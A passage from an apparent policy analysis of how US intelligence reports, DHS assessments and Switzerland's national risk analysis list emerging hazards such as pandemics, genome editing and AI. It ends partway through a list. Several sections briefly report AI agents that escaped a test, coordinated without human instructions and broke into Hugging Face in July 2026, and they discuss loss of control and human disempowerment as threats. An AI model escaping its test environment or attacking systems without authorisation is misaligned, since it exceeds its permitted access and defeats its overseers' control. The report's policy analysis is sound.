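ODNI says the report covers the "most direct, serious threats" to the country, mainly over the next year, including some where early attention could prevent something worse. It publishes no threshold for inclusion, such as a minimum probability or death toll, and nobody has to write a scenario. In Britain, by contrast, a department proposing a new risk has had to supply a rationale and enough evidence for officials to assess it.

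### Words instead of scores

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, defines "likely" and "probably" as 55–80%, "almost certainly" as 95–99% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Analysts are also supposed to explain how confident they are in a judgement, based on the quality of the evidence. The 2026 report uses "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout but doesn't include the scale or any confidence levels.

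These phrases suit different judgements from those in a risk register. Anything an American analyst calls "likely" would get the top likelihood score in Britain, where the highest band starts at 25%. Most of the risks that British planners worry about would be "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in American terms. ODNI includes some improbable disasters, such as a nuclear exchange with Russia, but gives no likelihood for them. It mostly uses "probably" for what adversaries think, have or intend, as when it says that Chinese officials "probably fear" the effects of a planned American missile defence system.

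One sentence about Taiwan comes close to a risk register entry because it gives a trigger, a target, a severity and a likelihood. ODNI writes that if the United States intervened in a war over the island, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. But the report does not give the probability of such a war, so a port manager could not use the sentence to compare the danger with that of a hurricane.

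The agencies also produce a classified version. Clapper (2013) said in *Worldwide Threat Assessment to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* that he had submitted an unclassified statement that year and a "much more detailed" classified one. A month earlier he had told senators that an open hearing on intelligence was "something of a contradiction in terms", according to excerpts published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

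Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot know how strong the evidence for a public judgement is, whether the agencies disagreed about it, or what they left out. A hazard missing from the public report may have a chapter in the classified one, so its absence shows only that the agencies did not discuss it in public. The same caution applies to every comparison between editions.

### Cyber attacks

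Clapper said in March 2013 that his statement "leads with cyber". Terrorism and organised crime came next, then weapons of mass destruction, as the Benton Institute's *Cyber Tops Intel Community's 2013 Global Threat Assessment* reported. East Idaho News' *Intel Heads Now Fear Cyber Attack More Than Terror* reported that this was the first time since September 2001 that extremism had not been the top concern.

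Cyber attacks led the list in 2010, three years earlier than the news reports suggested. Clapper's predecessor, Dennis Blair, opened his February 2009 testimony with the global economic crisis, and his written assessment of February 2010 with the cyber threat. Terrorism returned to first place in 2011 and 2012, and cyber attacks replaced it in 2013.

The order of topics in an assessment is a poor measure of their danger. Clapper (2016) still put cyber first in *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, but he noted that the order did not necessarily show each topic's importance. By 2026 the cyber section had moved to page 16, behind drugs, migration, terrorism, missiles, the Arctic, AI, quantum computing and space, though ODNI still called the threats to networks and infrastructure "critical". That April, The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment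 Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) complained that the agencies had understated cyber risks.

The section lists threats by attacker, starting with China as the most active and persistent, followed by Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups. The British register is organised mainly by target, with entries for water, hospitals and data centres. A company's security team may find the American version more useful, because different attackers use different methods. North Korea, for instance, places IT workers with false identities inside foreign companies, so a company can check new recruits more carefully. An emergency planner would learn less, because the section does not estimate how long any service would be out of action.

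### Pandemics

The agencies warned about pandemics for well over a decade before Covid-19. John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2006 that the agencies had widened their definition of biological threats to include natural pandemics. He considered a new strain of avian influenza the most pressing danger.

Clapper's 2013 statement was more specific. In the introduction, which beSpacific reproduced, he listed disease among the things analysts now monitored. In the section on health, he described a new respiratory pathogen that spreads easily and kills or incapacitates more than 1% of its victims. He expected such an outbreak to cause a global pandemic, probably within six months. His description was close to what happened in 2020, and it captured the hazard better than Britain's classified assessment, which described a small outbreak of a new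 disease.

In January 2019 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the world remained vulnerable to an influenza pandemic or another large outbreak that could cause massive death and disability. His testimony presented the last public assessment before Covid-19. In March 2020 TIME reported that the administration was holding back the next assessment, and that a draft warned the country was still unprepared for a pandemic. No public edition was released that year.

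Congress and the president receive these warnings in the assessment, but no department becomes responsible for a threat because analysts mention it. The report also contains no estimate of hospital beds or masks. Civil agencies have separate assessments for domestic emergencies. Similarly, German officials described a coronavirus pandemic in 2013 without making any single body responsible for preparing for it.

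Coverage of pandemics has since shrunk. The 2026 report has no section on them, only one sentence about Ebola, mpox and other diseases spreading to new parts of Africa and another that mentions the accidental release of pathogens. ODNI's August 2025 *Fact Sheet* on its reorganisation said that acting on global health issues fell "well outside" the office's core mission. To save about $29 million a year, ODNI was cutting back its National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which had taken on biosecurity during the Covid-19 pandemic. It argued that the National Intelligence Council already monitored weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes biological weapons more clearly than natural viruses.

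### Genome editing as a test of quick listing

Genome editing means making deliberate changes to an organism's DNA. CRISPR, which scientists described as an editing tool in 2012, made it much cheaper and easier. In February 2016 Clapper gave genome editing its own heading in the chapter on weapons of mass destruction, after sections on nuclear programmes and chemical weapons. ABC7 News reported that this was its first appearance in that chapter.

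The text was more cautious than its placement suggested. Clapper wrote that research in countries whose regulatory or ethical standards differ from the West's "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents or products, and that deliberate or accidental misuse "might" have far-reaching consequences for the economy and national security. He acknowledged that technical limits would still make it hard for researchers to achieve the changes they wanted.

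The entry did not name a country, a group or a type of attack. Kumst (2016) noted in *CRISPR* that the entry also gave no detail about specific techniques. The only recent development it described was a debate among biologists about making heritable edits to human embryos, eggs or sperm, which is a serious ethical question but has little to do with weapons.

Some specialists thought Clapper had singled out the wrong technology. Piers Millett, a biological weapons expert then at the Wilson Center, told MIT Technology Review that the choice surprised him because making a biological weapon still required mastery of a wide range of technologies. A group that could edit a bacterium would also have to grow it in quantity, keep it alive and spread it. On this view, the agencies had listed one well-publicised step in a long process as if it were the whole danger.

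Genome editing had a separate entry in the weapons chapter for one year. In 2017 the agencies moved it to a section on emerging technologies and wrote mainly about the need for ethical and regulatory rules. By 2019 they listed it as one of several advances in biotechnology that might help adversaries develop new biological weapons. In the 2026 assessment, "genomic editing" is one of four examples in a single sentence, alongside bioinformatics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. ODNI says such advances could lead to new biological threats or make accidental releases more likely.

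The broader wording partly addresses Millett's objection, since it no longer presents editing as sufficient on its own. But it is still too general to plan from. In ten years the agencies have not publicly described who might use an edited organism, or how.

The 2016 listing attracted attention. The Atlantic Council's article *Gene Editing* quoted Clapper's warning and reported on a discussion at which Mathew Burrows, the council's director of strategic foresight, called for strategic planning to deal with the threat. In September 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced Safe Genes, a programme to develop ways of controlling, blocking and reversing gene edits. DARPA committed $65 million to seven research teams in July 2017. The timing suggests that the listing may have influenced the programme, but DARPA's scientists also read the scientific journals and may not have needed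 the intelligence agencies to tell them about CRISPR.

Listing a technology quickly seems useful as a signal to people who already have money and a mandate. It takes little effort, and the agencies can correct a poor choice the following year. The genome editing entry contained nothing that a hospital or a local emergency planner could act on.

### AI from 2016 to 2025

AI appeared on the first page of the 2016 assessment, in the chapter on cyber and technology. Clapper distinguished "Narrow AI", which performs specialised tasks such as speech recognition, from "General AI", which would replicate many aspects of human thinking and was "perhaps still decades away". In a few lines he covered cyber attacks, foreign weapons, unemployment and "the risk of accidents and related liability issues". As an example of an accident that had already happened, he cited large stock market swings caused by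 unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms.

Later editions changed the emphasis several times. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the three most recent. The main changes since 2016 are:

| Edition | Place in the report | Main concerns about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Cyber and technology | Cyber attacks, foreign weapons, accidents, unemployment |
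| 2017 | Emerging technologies | Much the same list, now tied to adversaries' use of AI |
| 2018 | Emerging technologies | Automation of intelligence and cyber defence, jobs, privacy |
| 2019 | Emerging technologies | A global race, more autonomy, unexpected results when AI systems interact |
| 2023 | Disruptive technology | Development too fast for governments to prevent dangerous outcomes |
| 2024 | Disruptive technology | Fake content, surveillance, repression, help with chemical weapons |
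| 2025 | Mainly the parts on China and Russia | China's plan to lead the world by 2030, Russia's use of AI in battle |
| 2026 | Its own section under technological challenges | Competition with China, advanced chips, military use, human control |

In 2019 the agencies warned that interactions between several advanced AI systems could lead to unexpected outcomes. They were thinking of economic miscalculation and battlefield surprise. The warning now looks perceptive, because the coordination among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an unexpected outcome of such interactions. But by 2025 the agencies were writing mostly about what China and Russia might do with AI.

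### The 2026 report on AI

ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and treats it mainly as an area of competition between countries. It argues that leading the world in AI gives the United States an advantage, that other powers' progress threatens this advantage, and that China is the most capable competitor. It devotes a paragraph to advanced chips because only a few regions can make them.

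The report also treats AI as a military tool. ODNI says that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, and that it could help to design weapons and make drones more autonomous. The written section on cyber attacks does not mention AI. At the Senate hearing, however, the director, Tulsi Gabbard, said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, and gave the example of an extortion operation in August 2025 whose victims included health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

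Accidents get much less space. ODNI says it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering before wide deployment to reduce the risk of autonomy. Gabbard went further, speaking of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is recognisably a warning about loss of control, but neither she nor the report described how it might happen. The 2016 edition, which gave a stock market example, was more concrete about AI accidents than the longer discussion ten years later.

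The AI section describes the risks as serious but never uses "probably", "likely" or "almost certainly", so readers can't tell whether the agencies consider any of them probable. A shortage of data may be the reason. In the same report, the agencies project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Analysts can count missile factories and test flights, but they have no comparable way to count future AI accidents.

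The analysts finished the report four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the spring 2027 edition will be the first that can cover the incident. Congress has already pressed the agencies to think more broadly. At the end of August 2026 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence warned that a failure of imagination about AI could lead to a disaster comparable to the attacks of September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). Yet the opening letter of the committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) lists terrorists, hostile nations, cyber attackers and criminal organisations as possible sources of a threat, which leaves out an AI agent that escapes from an American company's test.

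### Foreign actors and the president's priorities

The agencies' main job is to collect intelligence about foreigners, and this affects how they describe a technology. Chinese AI fits that job because they can study China's plans, chips and military exercises. A badly designed test at a company in San Francisco is more naturally a matter for regulators. This division isn't strict, since the 2016 edition covered accidents and unemployment. But many of the most advanced AI systems are American, so a report that concentrates on foreign actors will tend to omit accidents involving those systems.

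Presidents also influence which threats come first. The law firm Steptoe noted that the 2025 edition was narrower than earlier ones and put criminal organisations at the top. In 2026 Gabbard told senators that the report followed the structure of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland, and that it conveyed the agencies' assessment, not her personal views. A president can choose the subjects without dictating the judgements, so both statements can be true. An elected government is entitled to decide what its intelligence agencies work on, but a reader who sees a hazard move up or down the list cannot tell whether the danger has changed or only the government's interest in it.

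Disinformation is the clearest example. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to produce fake content, and senior officials told Congress about its use in election interference. Defense One found no meaningful mention of either in the 2026 report or at the hearing. The report contains no evidence that foreign governments had stopped making fake videos. By then, ODNI had cut back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked such campaigns. ODNI said that other offices already did this work and that the previous administration had used the centre to justify suppressing free speech.

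The same reorganisation moved core functions from ODNI's centres for biosecurity, cyber threats and foreign influence into the National Intelligence Council and another part of the office. ODNI also planned to cut its own size by nearly half, and it removed the council's leaders, whom it accused of politicisation. The council may work better with everyone in one place, as ODNI expects, but the people who write the annual report now have more subjects to follow and fewer colleagues elsewhere in the office to help them.

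In October 2026, Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, also took charge of AI policy at the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton may bring the agencies' warnings directly into decisions about AI. But his office will also produce the 2027 assessment, and its warnings might cast doubt on policies he is responsible for.

### The end of *Global Trends*

The Annual Threat Assessment looks mainly one year ahead. The National Intelligence Council had published a longer forecast, *Global Trends*, roughly every four years since the late 1990s. It looked decades ahead and covered both possible shocks and slow changes such as migration and a warming climate.

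Global Trends 2025, published in November 2008, described how a new, highly contagious respiratory illness might emerge by 2025, probably in a densely populated area where people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. It named avian influenza as the most likely source but also mentioned the SARS coronavirus. In its scenario, travellers with few or no symptoms carry the disease abroad despite travel restrictions. Britain's current scenario for a new disease leaves out this kind of silent spread, which a longer view could add.

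In August 2025 Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, and rejected its draft of the next edition. ODNI said the draft violated professional standards for analysis and promoted a political agenda that conflicted with all the president's national security priorities. Outsiders cannot check whether the draft violated those standards, because ODNI did not publish it. Agreement with the president's priorities would be a strange test for a long-range forecast, which is meant partly to alert a government to problems it has not made a priority.

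Former officials told The New York Times that the climate change section of the Global Trends report had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the report had ever had a political agenda and called the attack on its authors offensive.

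ODNI has also told its research agency to invest in near-term problems rather than long-term concepts. The annual report is now the main public intelligence forecast for a technology that might become dangerous in five years, and analysts can include such a danger only if they judge that it deserves attention now. A future president could revive *Global Trends*, but the report traditionally appears soon after an inauguration and takes months of work, which a new team hired in January 2029 would have to start from scratch.

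## What does the United States use for domestic emergencies?

The United States has no published national risk register, although the federal government has made three attempts at something similar. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared 23 kinds of emergency in a largely classified assessment, which it updated in 2015. A 2022 law led to a public report on threats to civilisation, including AI. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register within 240 days. That deadline passed in November 2025, and the White House does not appear to have published a register by early December 2026.

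### The 2011 assessment

In March 2011 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 8, which called for a National Preparedness Goal, a description of what the country should be able to do in an emergency. To help officials set the goal by identifying which emergencies mattered most, the Secretary of Homeland Security led the Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA), with help from the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment Unclassified Documentation of Findings* describes it as the country's first national risk assessment. A central aim was to compare attacks numerically with accidents and natural disasters. British officials did not put these on a common scale until 2019.

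The full results are classified, but *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (DHS, 2011) lists the events and explains the method. The assessment covered only events with a distinct beginning and end and a clear link to homeland security, which ruled out border violations, cancer and car accidents. It also excluded demographic and economic trends, which DHS wanted to cover in later editions.

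An early plan, kept in the same file as the *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Technical Appendix* (2015), was to assess events that were "generally catastrophic in nature". Many of the thresholds that DHS eventually chose were much lower, and they varied by type of event:

| Event | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire | Over $100 million in direct economic losses |
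| Accidental contamination of food | 100 people in hospital and a response in several states |
| Dam failure | One death |
| Armed assault or bombing | One death or injury |
| Cyber attack on data | $1 billion in economic losses |
| Cyber attack on physical infrastructure | One death or $100 million in economic losses |
| Space weather, nuclear terrorism and several others | None |

DHS set no minimum for some events because an incident can alarm the whole country even if it kills few people and costs little. It set the other minimums using expert advice and the available data, and declined to put a dollar value on a death. The summary does not explain why an attack on data had to cost ten times as much as one on physical infrastructure to meet the minimum.

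### Frequency instead of chance

DHS estimated how many times a year an event would happen, since some events occur more than once a year. British officials estimate the chance of at least one occurrence, which gives less detail about common emergencies. An event expected once a decade has about a 39% chance of happening within five years, if occurrences are independent, so it would get the top British likelihood score. An event expected three times a year would get the same score, although it is thirty times as frequent.

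DHS assessed six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. It reported them separately because it did not think combining them into one score was feasible. Analysts gave low, best and high estimates, and reported only the differences between risks that were significant despite the uncertainty. Where the figures were too poor, as with the frequency of severe space weather, they described the event in words.

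This is an honest way to treat a hazard with little history, but it makes the hazard hard to rank. Suppose analysts think a new kind of accident could happen anywhere from once in ten years to once in a thousand, and would kill between 100 and 10,000 people. The expected toll is then between 0.1 and 1,000 deaths a year, which could put the accident near the top of the list or near the bottom.

DHS also warned that estimates based on historical data might miss rare but severe events, particularly technological accidents. The four types of technological accident it listed were contaminated food, chemical releases, dam failures and damage to nuclear reactors, all from long-established industries. The published summary does not mention AI.

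### The cyber entries

DHS divided cyberattacks into two entries in the assessment, based on the kind of damage. One covered attacks that corrupt data or make it unavailable, and the other covered attacks with effects "beyond the computer", such as broken machinery.

DHS noted that a cyber attack could also cause the power grid or the financial system to fail. But grid failure had no entry of its own. Participants suggested adding it to a future edition, along with plant disease and transport system failure.

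Officials did more work on cyber risks for the 2015 update. The Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis' *Cyber-Risk Scoping Study for the Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) covered the leading categories of risk from 2015 to 2020. It focused on how incidents affect victims, which emergency planners need to know, rather than on attackers or software flaws. A July 2015 working draft, *Cyber Event affecting Data (Data as Target)*, kept the $1 billion threshold and gave examples such as altered records in a health care or financial system.

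### Why DHS did not keep it up

The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Summary of Findings* is the last known edition. It is dated November 2015 and marked "Not for Public Dissemination or Release". DHS does not appear to have explained publicly why it stopped producing new editions, but the assessment's origins suggest some reasons.

Officials had carried out the risk assessment to help write the National Preparedness Goal, so it had served its main purpose once the goal existed. According to DHS, the president's directive called for a goal, a preparedness system and a report; DHS did not list a regular risk assessment. Most of the results were secret, so few people outside government could have relied on the next edition or complained when it failed to appear.

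In 2016, DHS's policy office also asked RAND, an American research organisation, to identify the greatest risks to homeland security and help the department set priorities among its missions (RAND, 2018). In slides on this kind of work for DHS, RAND included persistent problems as well as sudden events, but only hazards that DHS is responsible for mitigating. That scope makes sense for one department's planning, but a national register also has to cover emergencies that other departments lead on.

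### The law on global catastrophic risk

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2023. It deals with events that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause human extinction. The Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years, according to RAND's analysis for the department and FEMA (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). The first report was due within a year, with another every ten years.

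Rare disasters are much more likely to fall within a 30-year window than within the shorter windows in the British register. A catastrophe with a steady 1% chance each year has a 2% chance of happening within two years, 5% within five and 26% within thirty. But a 30-year window extends to 2054, and nobody can say with much confidence what AI will be able to do then.

RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists the six hazards the report covers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND found that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade.

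In a full chapter on AI, Van Abel and colleagues consider partly how it could make other catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage. They also discuss the disruption of social, economic and infrastructure systems, and "global human disempowerment", in which people lose the ability to direct their own future. The British government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published nine months later, left out loss of control.

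The chapter discusses the uncertainty and timing of the risk from AI separately from how the risk will change over the next decade. This separation is useful for a new hazard because analysts can often agree that a danger is growing long before they agree on its size.

But the report would be of limited use to a local emergency planner because it concerns disasters on the scale of civilisation. An AI incident that closed the hospitals of three states for two weeks would be far too small for it to cover, and would fit better in a national risk register.

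### The order for a National Risk Register

Section 3(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which President Trump signed on 18 March 2025, told the national security adviser to coordinate the development of a National Risk Register with the budget director and the relevant agencies. The deadline was 240 days later, on 13 November 2025. The register should identify, articulate and quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users". Officials must then review and revise it at least every four years.

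The register is meant to have more influence on spending than the British one. Its figures should inform federal budget priorities and investments by states and private companies. They should also inform the intelligence agencies, whereas in Britain intelligence mainly helps officials score the risks.

The order does not mention AI. Its examples of risks are cyber attacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather. It names only natural and malign risks, whereas DHS in 2011 also had a group for accidental events. An attacker's use of AI would plainly count as malign, but a dam that fails through poor maintenance does not clearly qualify, nor does an AI agent that escapes from a badly configured test. Officials could read the order broadly, but they could also cite its wording to leave out loss of control.

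### Does the register exist?

Officials may have a draft, but public evidence suggests the work is late. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the policy documents due under the order were not available. The order also required a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, by mid-June 2025. According to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026), Trump issued the strategy on 23 June 2026, a little over a year late.

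The strategy refers to the "implementation of a National Risk Register" as something still to come, though the register was by then seven months overdue. The order requires officials to publish the strategy but not the register, so they could finish the register and keep it secret, as DHS did with most of the 2011 results. Nobody outside government can therefore tell whether any draft covers AI.

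The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) suggests what officials will look for. It calls for figures based on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It mentions AI only as something the country should build and use, including "trustworthy" American systems that could increase resilience.

Excluding fantastical scenarios is reasonable, and British planners similarly set aside highly unlikely variations. But a hazard can look speculative until it first happens. The White House issued the strategy a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In June, an official might have rejected a scenario in which hundreds of agents coordinate an attack without human instructions, but a month later planners could cite the break-in as an example.

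In 2011 DHS concluded from its assessment that the country needed an "all-hazards" approach, meaning general capabilities that help in many kinds of emergency. The White House now believes that this approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and wants investment aimed at particular risks. If officials spend according to the list of risks, omissions from it will matter much more, because general capabilities give some protection even against a hazard that nobody listed.

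### Who would handle an AI emergency?

No law or order of 2026 appears to give one agency the job. The closest is an order that Trump signed on 2 June, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which divides work on AI and cyber security among several bodies:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, issues directives to protect civilian federal computer systems and helps hospitals, banks and utilities to get defensive tools.
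- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse, with companies that choose to take part, to find software flaws and distribute fixes.
- The National Security Agency decides which AI models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. These measures could reveal a dangerous capability early, but the classified tests the order requires measure what a model can do, not how often it acts without authorisation. The section on prosecution likewise assumes a person is using the AI.

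If AI agents attacked several kinds of infrastructure at once, the government would divide responsibility by target. According to the Congressional Research Service, critical infrastructure is divided into 16 sectors, each with one or more lead agencies. The health department leads on hospitals, the Environmental Protection Agency on water and DHS on communications, while CISA coordinates across the sectors. This resembles the British practice of listing cyber attacks by target, and has the same weakness when one cause affects all the targets.

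CISA would be an obvious candidate to lead, but its October plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*. The Congressional Research Service also notes news reports from spring 2025 that the agency could lose up to a third of its workforce. The other candidate is FEMA, which coordinates federal help when an incident overwhelms state and local authorities. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this role. FEMA could help with water, shelter and supplies, but someone else would have to find and stop the agents.

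In its resilience strategy, the White House wants states, companies and households to take more responsibility, and complains that the federal government has become the "risk owner" even for routine incidents. It accepts a federal role in events that no state can manage alone. A fast-moving attack by AI agents would probably be one, but the strategy doesn't name the agency that would take charge.

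### A law compared with an order

The legal duty led to a public assessment that covers AI, which RAND published about ten months after the deadline Congress set for DHS. Congress had similar success when it made the Annual Threat Assessment compulsory. The instruction to develop a register has produced nothing public, more than a year after its deadline.

These are only a few cases, and the 2011 assessment is a counterexample. DHS completed it within nine months of a presidential directive, without an Act of Congress. A president who wants an assessment can evidently get one quickly. A law is more useful later, when the original sponsors have left and officials have other priorities, because congressional committees can then ask for a legally required report that they haven't received. By its own terms, Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and a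 later president could revoke it.

A law can also require agencies to keep updating a poor list. Early federal lists of important infrastructure grew from 160 sites in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2007, Congress responded by requiring a classified list of the most important assets, updated annually. That list had 1,404 entries in 2021, but CISA and others told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the results were of little use.

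The catastrophic risk law's ten-year reporting interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI. DHS need not report to Congress again until the 2030s, however much the technology changes. The order's four-year limit is better, and officials may revise the register sooner, but they have not yet produced a first edition.

The *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026*, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in the House in July 2026, would put more of this work into law by requiring the government to produce a national resilience strategy.

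## How do other countries handle new hazards?

Switzerland has published four national risk analyses since 2013, and the latest scores 44 emergencies. None is about AI, which Swiss officials keep on an unscored list of developments to watch. The Netherlands assigns its risk analysis to a network of research institutes and intelligence services, and its security agencies have analysed AI in a separate document. Norway, Ireland and New Zealand differ from both in who draws up the list and how much of it is public.

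| Country | Who prepares the list | What qualifies | Revision | Cyber and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Research institutes and both intelligence services | Threats to national security, including accidents and disease | 2019 and 2022, with a trend analysis in 2024 | Cyber threats in the 2022 analysis, AI in a separate one in 2024 |
| Switzerland | The civil protection office, with 265 experts | Events that have happened somewhere or could within ten years | Every five years | One scored cyber attack, AI on a watch list |
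| Norway | The civil protection directorate | Serious crises that could strike the country | Yearly at first, later less often | A cyber attack but no AI scenario in the 2019 collection |
| Ireland | The prime minister's department | Strategic risks, including economic and social ones | Yearly or nearly so | Cyber security on the list before 2021 |
| New Zealand | The prime minister's department | Risks of national significance | Inside government | Scored entries not public |

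### How Switzerland chooses its hazards

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS in German) compiles a long catalogue of hazards, then picks some of them to score and develop into detailed scenarios. Its current catalogue, *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023), lists 107 hazards, from hailstorms to damage to cultural property. A hazard qualifies if it has already happened in Switzerland or abroad, or could appear within the next ten years. It must also be relevant to civil protection, be able to do significant harm to the population, and range in severity from an everyday event to a national disaster.

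Switzerland's ten-year horizon makes it easier to include new technologies. For example, a dangerous capability expected in four years would pass the Swiss test but would have failed the British test of 2019.

According to FOCP's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), the office then selects hazards that have caused a disaster in Switzerland, that have caused major damage abroad and could plausibly do so in Switzerland, or that could cause a disaster. The last condition would include almost any serious hazard, and the office sets no minimum probability. Switzerland therefore scores a meteor strike, which British officials left out.

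The office consults the federal agencies responsible for each subject before it makes its selection. For the latest edition it also drew on 265 experts, of whom 180 worked in the public sector, 68 in the private sector and only 17 in academia. This mix is good for working out how a power shortage would affect hospitals and railways, but probably less suited to assessing a technology that few officials have worked with.

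BABS's *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) describes how the analysis grew from 12 scenarios in 2013 to 33 in 2015 and 44 in 2020. The latest edition, published in February 2026, also has 44 because the office added three (rockfall, heavy rain with surface runoff, and a gas shortage) and dropped three.

One of the deleted scenarios was a data centre failing completely and losing all its data. The office dropped it because cloud services had made it outdated and it mattered less to civil protection than other hazards. Five months later, Britain added its entry on a cyber attack on data centres. An outage and an attack are different events, but the two governments reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much data centres matter to emergency planners.

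### AI on the Swiss watch list

The Swiss catalogue sorts hazards and trends into four groups, each with its own response:

| Group | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Earthquake, power cut, cyber attack | Analyse the risk and plan measures |
| Possible new hazards | Loss of biodiversity, antibiotic resistance | Observe and act |
| Developments that affect many hazards | Climate change, population growth | Use the opportunities and clarify the risks |
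| Little-known developments | Artificial intelligence | Collect information |

AI is in the group of hazards furthest from being scored. BABS expects it to benefit medicine, energy production and workplace safety, but warns that AI and computer systems that make their own decisions could create significant risks for society if people misuse them or use them wrongly. It also mentions AI in warfare. BABS discusses nanotechnology in the same passage of the catalogue and concludes that it is "noch zu früh" (still too early) to make reliable statements about the harm from either technology.

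Swiss analysts had been thinking about AI for some time. Brem (2021), writing after the 2020 edition, named the misuse of AI and autonomous systems as a possible source of new hazards. The office also commissions regular trend studies from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and uses them to revise the catalogue. The latest study, *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), covers twelve trends and includes a chapter on big data and AI.

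By February 2026, BABS had still not listed AI as a separate hazard. In the risk report, it discusses AI under "converging technologies", meaning the combination of AI with fields such as robotics and biotechnology. Automatic control could make power grids and other infrastructure more resilient, but it could also increase the risk of widespread failures or targeted attacks.

A lack of statistics can't fully explain this caution, because the office relies on expert estimates to score a dirty bomb attack and a severe solar storm, and admits that it has no statistical basis for either. Above all, analysts seem to need a scenario. According to the catalogue, the causes and effects of the listed hazards are mostly well known, so analysts can write a representative course of events. Physicists know roughly what a dirty bomb would do to a city street, for example. In 2023 nobody could have described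 an AI emergency in comparable detail, but analysts could now start from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

The office could add hazards before the 2030 edition. It plans to keep checking whether to add any, and to extend its charts once it has analysed new ones. It intends to include watch-list items in the risk analysis when more information is available, but it has published no trigger or deadline for moving an item off the list, so someone will have to judge when there is enough information. British officials had a similar category in 2019 for weakly supported proposals, which they kept "under review".

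The Swiss likelihood scale could also lead experts to underestimate how likely a new technology is to cause a disaster. It has eight classes, and FOCP describes each one partly by past events. The rarest class is for events expected less than once in 30,000 years, with "only isolated, if any, known events worldwide". A three-year-old technology that has caused no disaster fits that description, whatever its real risk. Experts may give their own figure instead of choosing a class, and they would need to do so for a new hazard.

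### One Swiss cyber attack, from evidence to score

The Swiss catalogue lists five cyber hazards: crime, espionage, sabotage, subversion, and operations during armed conflict. These categories mostly describe the attacker's aim, whereas Britain divides its cyber entries mainly by target. For scoring, the Swiss office uses a single scenario, a long campaign that combines crime, sabotage and subversion. This scenario was already in the 2020 edition.

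BABS's file on this scenario, *Cyberattacco* (2026, Italian version), starts with real attacks. In January 2025 an activist group disrupted a Swiss bank's cash machines and online banking, and four days later it disrupted telephones and email in the federal administration for about 45 minutes. Later that month a pro-Russian group attacked Swiss websites every day during the World Economic Forum in Davos. The file also describes how a 2022 attack on a satellite network that served Ukraine cut operators in Germany off from the remote controls of their wind turbines.

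Analysts next outline three versions of the hazard:

- In a "significant" attack, the method is familiar, defenders can respond quickly and the attack happens only once.
- In a "major" attack, the attackers strike in waves and defenders need several days to develop countermeasures.
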